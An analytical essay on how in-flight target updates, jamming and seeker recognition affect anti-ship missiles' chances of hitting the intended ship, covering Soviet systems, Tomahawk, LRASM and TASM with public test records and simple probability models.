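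Both studies were mainly about land. The council's examples include tanks, armoured carriers and mobile missile launchers, and the only vessels are patrol boats. At sea, no hills hide the target, and a large warship needs a minute or more to reverse course, so it cannot dodge as a vehicle can. Away from ports and shipping lanes, other ships may be tens of kilometres away instead of 900 metres. An anti-ship seeker can also reach much further than 1.5 nautical miles. With a reach of 10 kilometres to each side, it can tolerate a position almost 11 minutes old on an empty sea, a much wider margin than in any row of the table.

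The requirement tightens further where ships are close together. For a convoy on land with vehicles 150 feet apart, the committee recommends either much more accurate targeting or an effective ability to recognise the target. A warship among fishing boats is a similar problem, though the gaps are usually wider. An empty sea helps a weapon without a seeker very little, because false contacts never affected it and a 150-metre ship at 30 knots still moves its own length in about ten seconds.

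### Soviet aircraft and missiles

In the 1960s, the Soviet Navy built an update loop around the Tu-95RTs, a version of its long-range propeller-driven bomber. The aircraft carried a very large radar under its belly as part of a targeting system named Uspekh ("success") (Kopp 2007, *Soviet Maritime Reconnaissance, Targeting, Strike and Electronic Combat Aircraft*). According to an older account on the website Air Power Australia, compiled from open sources in the 1980s, the aircraft relayed its radar picture to ships and submarines. Their crews could then aim missiles with a range of about 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres) at targets that their own radars could not detect.

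The link could also carry data from the missile back to the launcher. U.S. Naval Institute's *Their Sea Based Aviation* (1982) describes submarine-launched missiles with an autopilot, mid-course corrections and a radar seeker for the terminal phase. It adds that, by some accounts, the SS-N-3 sent its seeker's radar picture back to the submarine, where the crew could evaluate the targets and direct the missile towards one. If those accounts are right, a crew beyond the horizon could choose the ship late in the flight, using 1960s electronics. An American missile of the 1980s, the SLAM, worked similarly at shorter range. A land-attack relative of the Harpoon, it sent an infrared picture to the launching aircraft about a minute before impact so that the pilot could pick the aimpoint, according to Naval Gazing's *The Harpoon Family* (2019).

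This control put the submarine at risk. The submarine had to surface to launch the SS-N-3, and Naval Gazing notes that guiding the missile afterwards gave an enemy more time to attack the submarine. Flying high also exposed the missile to radar. The later SS-N-12 cruised at about 30,000 feet on a 300-nautical-mile shot. A missile at that height stays above a surfaced submarine's horizon for about 400 kilometres, which suits a direct radio link, but enemy radars can detect the missile from just as far away.

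The Soviet Navy later relied less on steering missiles in flight. The U.S. Naval Institute article reports that the SS-N-19, carried by the new Oscar-class submarines, apparently had no mid-course guidance, and that the submarine used satellite data to move within range. Kopp writes that the Tu-95RTs shifted from direct missile guidance to finding targets for the launching ships and submarines, until satellites replaced the aircraft in the early 1990s. One advantage of not guiding the missile is that the submarine can leave as soon as it has fired.

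American planners rejected the Soviet method for the first anti-ship Tomahawk. According to Naval Gazing, the US submarine force's emphasis on stealth ruled out the coordination that such updates required. The Navy relied instead on fresh reports at launch and on search patterns, which cut the missile's effective range from about 450 nautical miles to 250.

### The Tomahawk test of 2015

On 27 January 2015, the destroyer USS Kidd launched a land-attack Tomahawk near San Nicolas Island, off California, and the missile hit a moving ship. Friedman (2015), in *World naval developments Feb 2015*, notes that this was unusual because the Tomahawk had no seeker and the F/A-18 fighter tracking the ship had no direct link to the missile.

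The missile first flew a planned route. The aircraft sent the ship's position to a control centre at China Lake, California, which passed updated data to the missile, according to a statement in Al Defaiya's *US Navy, Raytheon Conduct Tomahawk Block IV Flight Tests* (2015). The missile then changed course towards the ship. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates synthetic guidance technology with Tomahawk missile* says the team kept the cost down by adapting communications the Tomahawk already used. A video of the test shows the missile going through a shipping container on the target vessel, according to *Tomahawk Missile Punches Hole in Moving Target*, a summary of a USNI News report.

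Fox News' *Tomahawk cruise missile hits moving ship target* reported that Bob Work, then the deputy defence secretary, called the result "a 1,000 mile anti-ship cruise missile" and a potentially "game-changing" capability at little cost. The missile could certainly fly that far, and the test showed that the entire loop could work without a seeker. But the target was a test vessel on a Navy range, and NAVAIR's account doesn't give the vessel's speed or the interval between updates, or mention any evasion or jamming. A ship on a steady course is far easier to hit than the evading target in the council's model, because its predicted position stays accurate for longer.

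The test also needed an aircraft to track the ship during the final approach. One reason not to have the aircraft fire its own anti-ship missile is that a fighter can carry only a few large missiles, while destroyers and submarines can launch many more from far away. An aircraft that only has to track the ship can also stay further away than one that has to drop a short-range weapon. Even so, the attacker must risk an aircraft or have another sensor in place.

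The Navy chose to give the new anti-ship Tomahawk a seeker rather than rely on updates alone, which makes sense if it expected updates to be less frequent and less accurate in war than on a test range. The link remains useful. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page dated December 2025, says that the latest missiles can still receive new target positions in flight, and lists the anti-ship version among their future capabilities.

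### Who can supply the updates now?

Aircraft are still the simplest source, because one aircraft can watch the same ship for hours and report as often as its radar measures. The US Navy flies crewed P-8A patrol aircraft and large MQ-4C Triton drones, both with radars for searching the sea. The Air Force has retired JSTARS, which tracked moving targets on land and whose 30-second reports the council used as its benchmark. Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says* reports that satellites are to replace it. GMTI stands for ground moving target indication, a radar technique that separates moving objects from their background by the change in frequency of their echoes. Despite its name, the American satellite programme is also meant to track ships.

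That programme is unfinished. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in August that satellites that could help with this tracking were already in orbit and that the first ones dedicated to it could launch in 2028. The outlet corrected its story after the Space Force clarified that satellites due to launch the following year could "enable" the mission but were not built for it. Defense News' *Space force preps infrastructure operators for target tracking mission* (2025) describes the interim equipment as low-end radars and optical sensors. Officials quoted by Albon and Losey (2025), in *Defense officials advocate for diverse target-tracking architecture*, wanted to keep both aircraft and satellites until the Pentagon had decided on an overall design.

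The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that runs American spy satellites, had nearly 200 small satellites in its new constellation by December 2025. Its deputy director, Christopher Povak, said they had cut the time between collecting and distributing data from hours to "single digit" minutes and should reach seconds in the coming years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. But Hess and Holland claim that satellites were delivering ship positions within seconds in the 1980s. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the older satellites collected something quicker to process than images, such as radio signals.

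Povak's figures concern time late, but the interval between reports matters just as much. If a satellite observes a ship every 30 minutes and the data takes nine minutes to arrive, the radius of the area of uncertainty for a 30-knot ship can reach 36 kilometres. Cutting the delay to a few seconds reduces the radius to 28 kilometres, while halving the interval instead reduces it to 22. A satellite in low orbit passes over a stretch of sea within minutes, so frequent reports require many satellites, and their measurements have to be combined into a single track. An NRO official told Defense Daily that the size of the constellation will depend on how often users need to view a target.

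In 2026, Douglas Schiess, nominated to lead the Space Force, listed tracking moving targets from space among the top priorities, according to Wolfe's *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities* (2026). By September, the service had set up its first operational unit for the task, Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reported. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion award to SpaceX the same year, but for a separate system that tracks aircraft.

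Until the dedicated satellites are in orbit, an American commander who wants a ship's position updated every minute or two will probably need an aircraft within radar range of it. An aircraft flying at 10,000 metres must be within about 400 kilometres of the ship, where Chinese fighters and long-range air-defence missiles could reach it in a war with China.

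## What does the weapon do when the updates stop?

A missile stops receiving new positions for its target ship if fighters chase away the aircraft tracking the ship, or if the enemy jams the missile's radio link. In the first case the link may still work, which would let a commander call off the attack or redirect the missile. Jamming removes that option too, even though the aircraft's crew still know where the ship is.

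### How updates fail

A jammer transmits noise on the link's frequency to drown out the message at the missile's receiver. The horizon limits a jammer as it does a radio link, so a jammer 30 metres up on the target ship can affect a missile flying at 30 metres only over the last 45 kilometres or so. A subsonic missile covers that distance in three minutes, in which a 30-knot ship moves less than 3 kilometres, so the ship's own jammer takes effect too late to hide it. Against a missile cruising at 3,000 metres, the same jammer has a clear path from about 250 kilometres. To cut off a low-flying missile early, the enemy needs a jammer on an aircraft, or one anywhere in the satellite's view that can drown out the satellite's receiver.

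Losing a satellite or relay aircraft cuts off every missile that depends on it, so the attacker needs another way to send updates. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* mentions a direct line-of-sight link as an option for the Tomahawk, whose updates went through fleet headquarters in early tests. A direct link would move control of the missile further down the chain of command, which the Navy may not be comfortable with.

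When the enemy destroys the tracking sensor or drives it off, the commander can at least order the missile to wait while another sensor looks for the ship. Sensors also fail without enemy action. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), one configuration of the Triton patrol drone is not reliable enough to sustain the planned pace of operations.

A sender may also stay silent on purpose, because an enemy can locate a transmitter by its signals. It can resume sending at any time, and one short message is enough to report that the ship has turned. But the tracking aircraft's radar also transmits, so keeping the link silent hides the aircraft only if it is tracking the ship passively.

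Jamming satellite navigation does a different kind of harm, because updates can then arrive on time and still lead the missile to the wrong place. An update gives the ship's latitude and longitude, and the missile must know its own position to fly there. Without GPS it relies on inertial navigation, whose error grows with time. The missile's own error, n, adds to the radius of the area it has to search:

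R = e + n + v × t

where t is the time since the last measurement of the ship's position. A good inertial system drifts by roughly one nautical mile an hour. Losing GPS for a whole flight therefore has the same effect as giving the ship one extra knot of speed. Over 500 kilometres that adds about a kilometre to the radius, compared with the 31 kilometres that the ship itself can move. A seeker can easily make up for a kilometre, but a weapon with no seeker would miss. The cheap inertial sensors in many drones drift much faster.

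Over land, the Tomahawk can correct its drift by comparing the ground below with stored maps, but over open water it has nothing to compare. The American military's main remedy is M-code, an encrypted GPS signal that is harder to jam. In March 2026, DOT&E reported that the full version had not been fielded because a new ground control system was delayed, although the older control system already provides the core capability.

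### Updates that end halfway

In this example, two identical missiles each fly 500 kilometres at 900 km/h towards a 30-knot ship. Both have the ship's exact position at launch. One then receives continuous, exact updates until it has flown 250 kilometres, and the other receives none. The table shows how far the ship could have moved since each missile's latest information.

| Time after launch | Distance flown | Radius if updates end halfway | Radius with no updates |
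|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 150 km | 0 km | 9 km |
| 16 min 40 s | 250 km | 0 km | 15 km |
| 25 min | 375 km | 8 km | 23 km |
| 33 min 20 s | 500 km | 15 km | 31 km |

On arrival, the partly updated missile has to search a circle of about 750 square kilometres, a quarter of the other missile's 3,000. With a 20-kilometre swath, one pass covers 76% of the smaller circle and 40% of the larger. If other ships are spread evenly over the sea, the smaller circle also contains a quarter as many ships that the seeker could mistake for the target.

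Less frequent updates shrink the advantage. Suppose updates arrive every ten minutes and are two minutes old on arrival. When the link fails at 16 minutes 40 seconds, the missile's newest position is the one that arrived at ten minutes, which the sensor measured at eight. By the end of the flight that position is 25 minutes old, and one pass covers 53% of the circle. A missile that launched with a two-minute-old report and received no updates would cover 38%.

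A break in communications within the last 160 kilometres does no such damage, because one pass still covers the whole circle. So an enemy who wants to hide the ship by cutting updates has to cut them before then.

Early updates also show whether the ship has turned. Suppose both missiles expect the ship to keep sailing north at 30 knots, but it reverses course after ten minutes. The partly updated missile learns of the turn before its link fails, and it arrives in the right place if the ship then holds its new course. The other missile flies to a point 43 kilometres from the ship. But if the ship reverses course at 20 minutes, after the link has failed, both missiles end up 25 kilometres away. A crew working with the jammers would know to wait until the link had failed before turning.

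### What the missile can do next

The missile first has to detect that it has lost contact. If its controllers send a message only when the ship turns, silence may mean that the ship has not turned or that the enemy is jamming the link. A regular signal confirming that the link works would distinguish the two cases, but it gives the enemy more transmissions to detect. Without contact, the missile can only follow instructions it received before launch.

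One such instruction is to fly to the ship's last predicted position and search. While the link is down, this is the missile's only chance of hitting the intended ship. In the halfway example with continuous updates, the ship is outside the swath of a single pass 24% of the time. A longer search raises the chance of finding it, but also takes the seeker past more other ships. According to Defense Media Network's *LRASM*, anti-ship missiles more than once missed their targets or were diverted by decoys during the Cold War, and went on to hit other vessels. With the link down, nobody can stop the attack if a neutral ship turns up.

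The missile could instead attack a preset alternative. A fixed target on land is the natural choice. The anti-ship Tomahawk will keep its land-attack role, so it could in principle store such a target in memory. The intended ship would then certainly escape. The commander would also have to approve the second target before launch and could not withdraw that approval if civilians moved in. Hitting a port or a coastal base may widen a war in a way that sinking a warship at sea would not.

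Waiting makes sense if the interruption is likely to be short. The land-attack Tomahawk can circle over an area until headquarters sends it new orders, according to Defense Industry Daily. Ten minutes of circling uses the fuel for 150 kilometres of flight and gives the enemy's air defences more time to find the missile. If the link is restored and the missile receives a fresh position, it has very little area to search. If the link is still down after those ten minutes, the radius in the halfway example has grown from 15 to 25 kilometres and the coverage of one pass has fallen from 76% to 50%.

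The last option is to abort, by flying into empty water or disarming the warhead. This keeps the missile from hitting the wrong ship, but it also gives up the intended target. If missiles abort whenever they lose contact, an enemy can defeat all of them by jamming the link for long enough, which gives navies a reason to avoid this option. But an abort order sent by radio can't reach a missile whose link has failed, so a navy that wants the missile to abort in that case has to program it to do so by default.

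As a compromise, a designer could let the missile search only if its newest report is less than, say, 11 minutes old. With a 20-kilometre swath, that keeps the ship within reach of a single pass. The limit could be shorter in busy waters. People would then decide before launch how much uncertainty to accept, but no limit could account for a ferry that sails into the area afterwards.

### LRASM without its links

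Governments publish little about which of these instructions their missiles carry. The Naval Strike Missile is a simple case because, according to DOT&E, it needs no support from the firing unit after launch. Its published range is about 185 kilometres, which it covers in 13 minutes at 450 knots. A ship can move 12 kilometres in that time, and one pass with a 20-kilometre swath covers 90% of the circle the ship could be in. A fresh report of the ship's position at launch is therefore often enough for a missile like this.

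LRASM flies much further. NAVAIR and DARPA state the design goal of depending less on data links and GPS, and NAVAIR adds the goal of working with less precise cueing. Neither agency says how imprecise the initial position can be, or how long the missile can go without a message before its chances of success drop. LRASM still has a data link and uses GPS to reach its initial point.

The missile's first free flight, in August 2013, gives some idea of how it finishes an attack on its own. Three moving vessels, each 260 feet (79 metres) long, were in the target area. According to Defense Media Network, the testers had stacked cargo containers on them to make them look like escort ships and fitted them with transmitters that imitated enemy radars. The missile hit the assigned vessel within several feet of the intended point. Artie Mabbett, who managed the programme at DARPA, said the purpose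 was to stress the sensors, and that the missile attacked only the ship the team had told it to.

The test showed that the onboard system could work from detection to impact. But it was a fairly easy test of flight without updates, because all three vessels were transmitting and neither DARPA nor Defense Media Network mentions any jamming.

Later tests used more missiles. DOT&E called the results of flights up to 2019 partially successful because of two hardware failures, though the programme office had mitigated their effects. DOT&E recommended testing the next version, LRASM 1.1, under the full set of expected operational conditions. The Navy put that version into service in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. In March 2024, fighters fired four of the missiles at a moving target, and DOT&E concluded from that year's results that the missile could hit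 its target in "benign conditions".

In March 2025, Navy fighters fired seven LRASMs at a moving target in a scenario that DOT&E describes as more stressing and operationally representative than the earlier ones. The detailed results are reserved for a classified report. DOT&E says that the live firings so far had taken place in benign environmental and threat conditions, and that the Navy had used simulations for harsher conditions but was still working to validate them. DOT&E considered the data too limited to judge whether LRASM 1.1 is effective. The public record therefore gives good reason to think that the missile can find a moving ship on a test range, but it contains no success rate for a flight in which an enemy jams both the missile's link and its GPS.

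The next version, LRASM C-3, is meant to fly further, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives its range as nearly 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres). After a flight that long without updates, one pass covers very little of the circle where the ship could be, which helps to explain why the Navy is also adding the beyond-line-of-sight link.

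The same article says that machine learning will help the C-3 tell targets apart and coordinate attacks despite intense jamming. This too is an expectation, as the missile is still in development. DOT&E's account of the upgrade mentions an improved library of target types, but not machine learning. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026), the Navy had scheduled the C-3's early operational capability, a first limited entry into service, for July to September 2026.

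The Navy is also fitting LRASM to the P-8A patrol aircraft, The Aviationist reports. A P-8A could then fire the missile and track the target with its own radar, if it could safely stay within range. That would remove one relay from the chain, but the enemy could eliminate both the launcher and the sensor by shooting down one aircraft.

The kill chain is still needed before launch. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy F-35C Completes First LRASM Flight Tests for Long-Range Anti-Ship Strike*, LRASM mainly reduces the need for continuous support at the end of the flight.

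### Why the Tomahawk needed a seeker

The land-attack Tomahawk could already receive a new aimpoint in flight, and NAVAIR had shown in 2015 that updates from an aircraft could guide one into a moving ship. The Navy still decided to add a seeker. Spokeswoman Kara Yingling told Defense Systems that the seeker would let the missile engage moving targets "in a heavily defended area".

A tracking aircraft is least likely to survive in such an area. If the missile's seeker reaches 10 kilometres to each side and the sea is otherwise empty, the aircraft could leave almost 11 minutes before the missile arrives.

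Chris Sprinkle, who ran the Tomahawk programme at the manufacturer, Raytheon, told Defense Systems that the seeker and the updates would complement each other. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Has Big Plans for the Lethal Tomahawk Missile*, Captain Mark Johnson, the Navy's programme manager, similarly said that the ability to hit a moving ship comes from the seeker "coupled with mid-course in-flight target updates". The Navy asked for $439 million in its 2017 budget to develop the hardware and software.

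Accounts of the seeker differ. Defense Industry Daily reported that Raytheon had earlier planned to test one combining active radar with a passive radio sensor. Janes lists a radio-frequency seeker, an infrared seeker and a two-way data link on the finished missile. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers* mentions plans to develop the passive seeker further, but says it is unclear which seeker the missile carries. This matters when updates stop because a passive radio sensor could shorten the search for a ship that is transmitting.

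### Sixteen test flights

In its report for 2016, DOT&E estimated that adequately assessing the new missile would take 36 test flights. The Navy had not written any requirements for the missile, so DOT&E based the number on the requirements for LRASM, which has a similar mission. A year later, DOT&E reduced the estimate to 16, assuming that the Navy would build a new simulator running the missile's actual software. The existing simulator was for land attack and didn't suit ships or the sea.

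Sixteen flights alone can't establish much. If every one hit the intended ship, that would show with 95% confidence only that the missile succeeds more than 83% of the time in the mix of conditions tested. By the same calculation, 16 flights without a strike on the wrong ship would be consistent with a rate of wrong strikes as high as 17%. Thirty-six flights without one would lower that limit to 8%. The smaller programme therefore relies heavily on the simulator, especially for jamming and crowded seas, which are hard to reproduce on a test range.

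The Navy at first planned much less. It wanted to put the missile into service after a quick reaction assessment, a short test meant to support a limited early deployment. DOT&E objected that this would be inadequate because the Navy might convert up to 4,000 existing missiles, which amounted to full deployment. The planned 2022 entry into service then slipped. In April 2023 the Navy moved the project off its rapid schedule and into the main Tomahawk programme, partly because of delays in development and production. The Navy carried out no operational tests of the anti-ship version in the year to September 2024, according to DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*.

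The quick reaction assessment finally took place between July and September 2025. In March 2026, DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether the missile was effective, and it didn't report how many test flights the Navy had made. The Navy had evaluated the fuze and the impact on the target, but not the warhead's effect on realistic ships. It also had not yet written the missile's requirements or submitted a full test plan for approval.

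Production went ahead in the meantime. In *Navy FY26 UPL* (2025), a list of priorities that its budget hadn't covered, the U.S. Navy asked to raise its purchase from 73 missiles to 86, the most the production line could make. Naval News reports that the missile reached early operational capability on surface warships in the same quarter as the assessment. The Navy has since authorised the purchase of 837 seekers. Janes thinks American forces have probably already used the missile in combat against Iran.

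## How often does a seeker searching alone find the right ship?

A missile that searches alone hits the intended ship only if its search covers the ship's position and its seeker doesn't accept another ship first. On a busy sea, accepting the wrong ship can easily be a bigger problem than searching the wrong area.

### A model of mistaken ships

Suppose the missile's search area contains the intended ship and N other ships. The missile meets them one at a time, in random order, and attacks the first one its seeker accepts. The seeker accepts the intended ship with probability p and any other ship with probability q. The National Research Council also used two such numbers to describe how well a sensor recognises targets.

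If the missile meets k other ships before the intended one, it has to reject all k of them, which happens with probability (1 − q)^k, and then accept the intended ship. Every k from 0 to N is equally likely, so the chance of hitting the intended ship is the average

p × [1 − (1 − q)^(N+1)] / [(N + 1) × q]

The missile rejects every ship, including the intended one, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − q)^N. In the remaining cases it attacks a wrong ship. The table uses p = 0.9 and excludes missiles that malfunction or are shot down.

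| Other ships | Intended ship, q = 0.2 | Wrong ship, q = 0.2 | Intended ship, q = 0.05 | Wrong ship, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 11% | 88% | 3% |
| 5 | 55% | 41% | 79% | 13% |
| 20 | 21% | 79% | 57% | 40% |

A seeker that wrongly accepts 20% of ships works tolerably well when only one other ship is around. With twenty others, the missile attacks a wrong ship nearly 80% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5% helps a great deal when there are five other ships, but with twenty, the missile still attacks a wrong one 40% of the time.

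When N is large, the formula comes close to p / [(N + 1) × q]. Doubling the number of ships then halves the chance of hitting the right one, unless q also halves. Even a seeker that always recognises the intended ship can hit it 90% of the time among five others only if q is no more than about 4%. Among twenty others, the limit is about 1%.

A designer can lower q by making the seeker stricter, but a stricter seeker also rejects the intended ship more often. Suppose a stricter setting cuts q from 0.2 to 0.05 and p from 0.9 to 0.7. With one other ship nearby, correct hits fall from 81% to 68%. With five, correct hits rise from 55% to 62%, and wrong hits drop from 41% to 15%. The best setting therefore depends on how many other ships are nearby, which the people programming the missile may not know.

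The model underestimates a seeker that can examine several ships before the missile commits to one, because picking the best match is easier than judging each ship alone. Suppose the seeker gives each ship a score, and the scores for intended and other ships follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a pass mark would give p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. Choosing the highest score then finds the right ship 79% of the time with five other ships present and 59% with twenty, compared with 55% and 21% in the model. LRASM may work somewhat like this, since in its first free flight it detected three vessels before locking on to one. But if the intended ship is outside the searched area, the best match is always a wrong ship, so the seeker also needs a minimum score.

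The model also treats each mistake as independent. In practice, a tanker that looks like the target to one missile will probably look like it to the next, so if one missile accepts it, the rest of a salvo with the same software may too.

### How lost updates turn into wrong hits

N grows with the area that the missile has to search, and therefore roughly with the square of the time since the last report.

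In the earlier example, two missiles fly 500 kilometres towards a 30-knot ship, one with updates until halfway and the other with none. On arrival, they have to search circles of about 750 and 3,000 square kilometres respectively. In coastal waters with one other ship for every 150 square kilometres, the smaller circle contains 5 other ships and the larger one 20. If both missiles have the same seeker, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, and search the whole circle where the ship could be, the partly updated one hits the intended ship 55% of the time and the other 21%. Losing the early updates raises the rate of wrong hits from 41% to 79%.

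Searching less doesn't help much. If the missile without updates makes a single pass, it covers 40% of its circle and comes across about eight other ships. It then hits the intended ship about one time in six instead of one in five, and a wrong ship 72% of the time instead of 79%.

The seeker finds the right ship more often in the open ocean. With one other ship for every 1,500 square kilometres, the circle that a missile without updates has to search contains two other ships, and a full search hits the intended ship 73% of the time. If the report was already an hour old at launch, the circle covers about 23,500 square kilometres and contains about 16 other ships. The chance of hitting the intended ship falls to 26%, even if the missile has enough fuel to search the whole circle.

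An attacker who knows where the other ships are can route the missile around some of them, but this requires recent reports on tankers and fishing boats as well as on the enemy. The National Research Council cites a 1992 paper by D. V. Kalbaugh, *Optimal Search Among False Contacts*, for search patterns that use such information or limit the harm to bystanders.

### Why slight recognition hardly helps

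The seeker in the council's model starts at the target's predicted position and searches outwards, which is better than checking ships in random order when the prediction is good. Even so, the density of false contacts mattered most. For the missile with the simple seeker, the committee found that a slight ability to recognise the target was essentially no help. The seeker had to reject about 60 or 70% of false contacts before the missile could manage with much less accurate or less frequent reports.

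A short calculation suggests why. Let D be the number of false contacts per square kilometre, scattered at random, and let the error in the predicted position follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in each direction. If the target is at a distance r from its predicted position, an outward search meets D × πr² false contacts on average before reaching it, and the seeker accepts a fraction q of those it examines. Averaged over all distances, the chance that the search reaches the target without a wrong acceptance is

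1 / (1 + 2π × D × q × s²)

For this to stay at 90%, D × q × s² must stay constant, so the tolerable position error grows only in proportion to 1/√q. The table compares this with the random-order model, again with p = 0.9.

| False contacts rejected | Intended ship hit, random order, five others | Tolerable position error, relative to rejecting none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 19% | 1.1 |
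| 50% | 30% | 1.4 |
| 65% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 79% | 4.5 |

Rejecting a fifth of the false contacts helps very little by either measure. Raising the rejection rate from 80% to 95% doubles the tolerable position error, about as much as raising it from zero to 80%. A modest improvement in recognition can therefore be very valuable in a good seeker but almost useless in a poor one.

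In the coastal waters of the earlier example, a seeker that rejects 80% of other ships needs a predicted position with a standard deviation of no more than 3.6 kilometres in each direction, compared with 1.6 kilometres for a seeker that accepts every ship. A 30-knot ship covers 3.6 kilometres in four minutes.

The committee doubted that anyone could afford a system built for the most crowded settings, with false contacts less than 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart. It suggested giving commanders a tool to predict a particular attack's chance of success, so that they could concentrate sensors on the target or choose another one. It also noted that a video link could let a person help recognise the target. That would be a good solution while the link works, but onboard recognition matters most when the link has failed.

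### The first anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's first anti-ship Tomahawk, known as TASM, searched for ships alone at long range. It had no link to a controller in flight, so finding the right ship depended on the report at launch, the search and the seeker.

According to Holland's *Outlaw Shark*, the missile's planned range was originally 140 miles. Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the project, extended it because Soviet anti-ship missiles could fly 250 miles, and a different engine then took the range past 300 nautical miles. The longer flight made a search programme necessary, and Locke modelled it on the scout bombers' search for the Japanese fleet at the Battle of Midway.

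In December 1976, the first of these missiles flew 175 nautical miles towards its target, then another 173 while searching, and found it 240 miles from the launch point. Holland describes this as the first long-range flight by an anti-ship cruise missile with no link to a controller. The flight showed that a missile could find a ship after a long search, but Holland doesn't mention any other ships that the missile had to reject.

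The missile searched in a serpentine pattern, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an online reference article. A passive receiver scanned for the enemy's radars, and an active radar locked on to a ship once the missile had detected one. Without the receiver, according to Naval Gazing, the missile would have been likely to attack the first ship it found. In the model, listening for the right radar can make q very low, but p also falls to nearly zero if the target keeps its radar off. Naval Gazing says crews tend to switch on their radars when they detect an incoming missile, which may be true, but the missile must first get close enough for them to detect it.

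The blog also mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only the height-finding radar of the Moskva class of Soviet helicopter carriers. The blog describes this as an odd choice because the Soviet Navy had only two of those ships.

According to Naval Gazing, targeting reports typically took several hours to arrive in the early 1970s, but usually less than an hour in the operational system. Holland writes that a submarine in the Outlaw Shark exercises received data as little as six minutes after detection. Hess and Holland give 20 minutes or more as typical, so six minutes was probably close to the best case.

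The search pattern used about 200 nautical miles of the missile's range, leaving an effective range of 250. With a 20-kilometre swath, a 200-nautical-mile search covers at most 7,400 square kilometres. If the report was 20 minutes old at launch, a 30-knot ship 250 nautical miles away could be anywhere in about 7,200 square kilometres when the missile arrived, so the missile could barely search the whole area. If the report was an hour old, the area was about 22,600 square kilometres and the missile could search only a third of it. Both estimates of the ship's area leave out its movement during the search, so the missile would have covered a smaller share than these figures suggest.

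The Navy also knew too little about the traffic near its targets. The firing ship or submarine was supposed to plan a path that would bring the missile to the target without passing merchant ships, which required knowing where those ships were. But Hess and Holland write that in the exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s, the sensors did not report every ship near the target that might accidentally decoy the missile.

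### The criticism at the time

Congress was worried about targeting from the start. In 1976, according to Hess and Holland, it gave the Navy a year to present a plan for targeting the missile or risk losing all of its funding. The Navy presented one the following year.

In February 1981, ten months before the Navy was due to decide whether to produce the submarine-launched version, GAO was still not satisfied with the Navy's over-the-horizon targeting. According to GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon seriously limited. Ship identification and damage assessment were especially weak. Some Navy officials expected to demonstrate an acceptable capability on submarines before the decision. GAO thought this would be very difficult,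 and objected that the tests had no specific criteria for success, took place in a structured environment and depended heavily on the scenario. It recommended setting such criteria and assessing the targeting system under more realistic conditions.

The auditors also questioned whether the Navy needed the missile at all. Nobody had officially approved the mission, and GAO considered the threat relatively low. The programme cost about $4.4 million per missile, five times as much as the Harpoon. These criticisms mainly concerned the targeting system and the case for buying the missile, so they are little evidence of how well the seeker worked once it was in the right place.

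In 1985, with the missile in service, a former Navy commander asked in an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute whether the Navy had spent millions on a weapon that it couldn't use at sea. The article listed the evasive answers that people typically gave when asked how a crew would know what was near the target, including that other shipping "shouldn't be there".

The article proposed sending a drone ahead to search the area by radar and then inspect the most likely contacts with an infrared or television camera. An aircraft crew outside the range of the target's missiles would study the results. The ship would fire only after someone had identified the target, so recognition would not be left to the missile's seeker at the end of the flight. However, the radar search alone would take two hours, and according to the article, the method would fail if the search area contained 100 ships.

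### What happened to 139 simulated missiles

Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation involving 139 of the missiles. Seventeen hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships and the remaining 61 hit nothing. The success rate was 12%, against a Navy goal of 90%.

Naval Gazing doesn't say who ran the simulation or where the results first appeared. It credits most of its details on targeting to a 2009 book by Norman Friedman, which Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Network-Centric Warfare* describes as essentially a history of command and battle management, mainly in the US Navy. The simulation may also come from that book. Because its origin is unclear, the precise numbers deserve some caution, although a poor result would fit what GAO and Hess and Holland report about the targeting.

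Of the 78 missiles that hit a ship, 22% hit the intended one. Random selection among four or five ships would do about as well. If the simulated enemy sailed in groups of that size, the receiver and the radar hardly helped to pick out the intended ship. If the groups were much larger, 22% would be evidence that they helped somewhat.

There was about one hit on a neutral ship for every two hits on the intended ship. This ratio can't be applied to other seas because it depends on how many merchant ships the simulation included, which Naval Gazing doesn't report. The 61 misses are just as hard to interpret, since air defences, mechanical failures or searching empty water could all have caused them.

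*Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, a RAND paper by Nyland (1979), also analysed attacks in which the identity of each ship was uncertain. It concluded that this confusion limited the ability of modern air-launched weapons to sink ships more than defences against sea-skimming missiles did. The strength of those defences was only illustrative, and Nyland warned that if it was realistic, the attacker would still face serious difficulty and would need the missiles to arrive together.

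Confusion also spreads the missiles across several ships, so the intended ship's defences have fewer to stop, even if the attacker fired enough to overwhelm them. If eight missiles each choose at random among four ships, the intended ship faces four or more of them only 11% of the time.

### Was the missile a failure?

Naval Gazing defends the missile by noting that half of the simulated shots hit an enemy ship of some kind. It adds that Soviet crews would have had to expect attack at any moment from an enemy far beyond the horizon who might have located them without transmitting. The threat could have disrupted Soviet operations more than the hits themselves.

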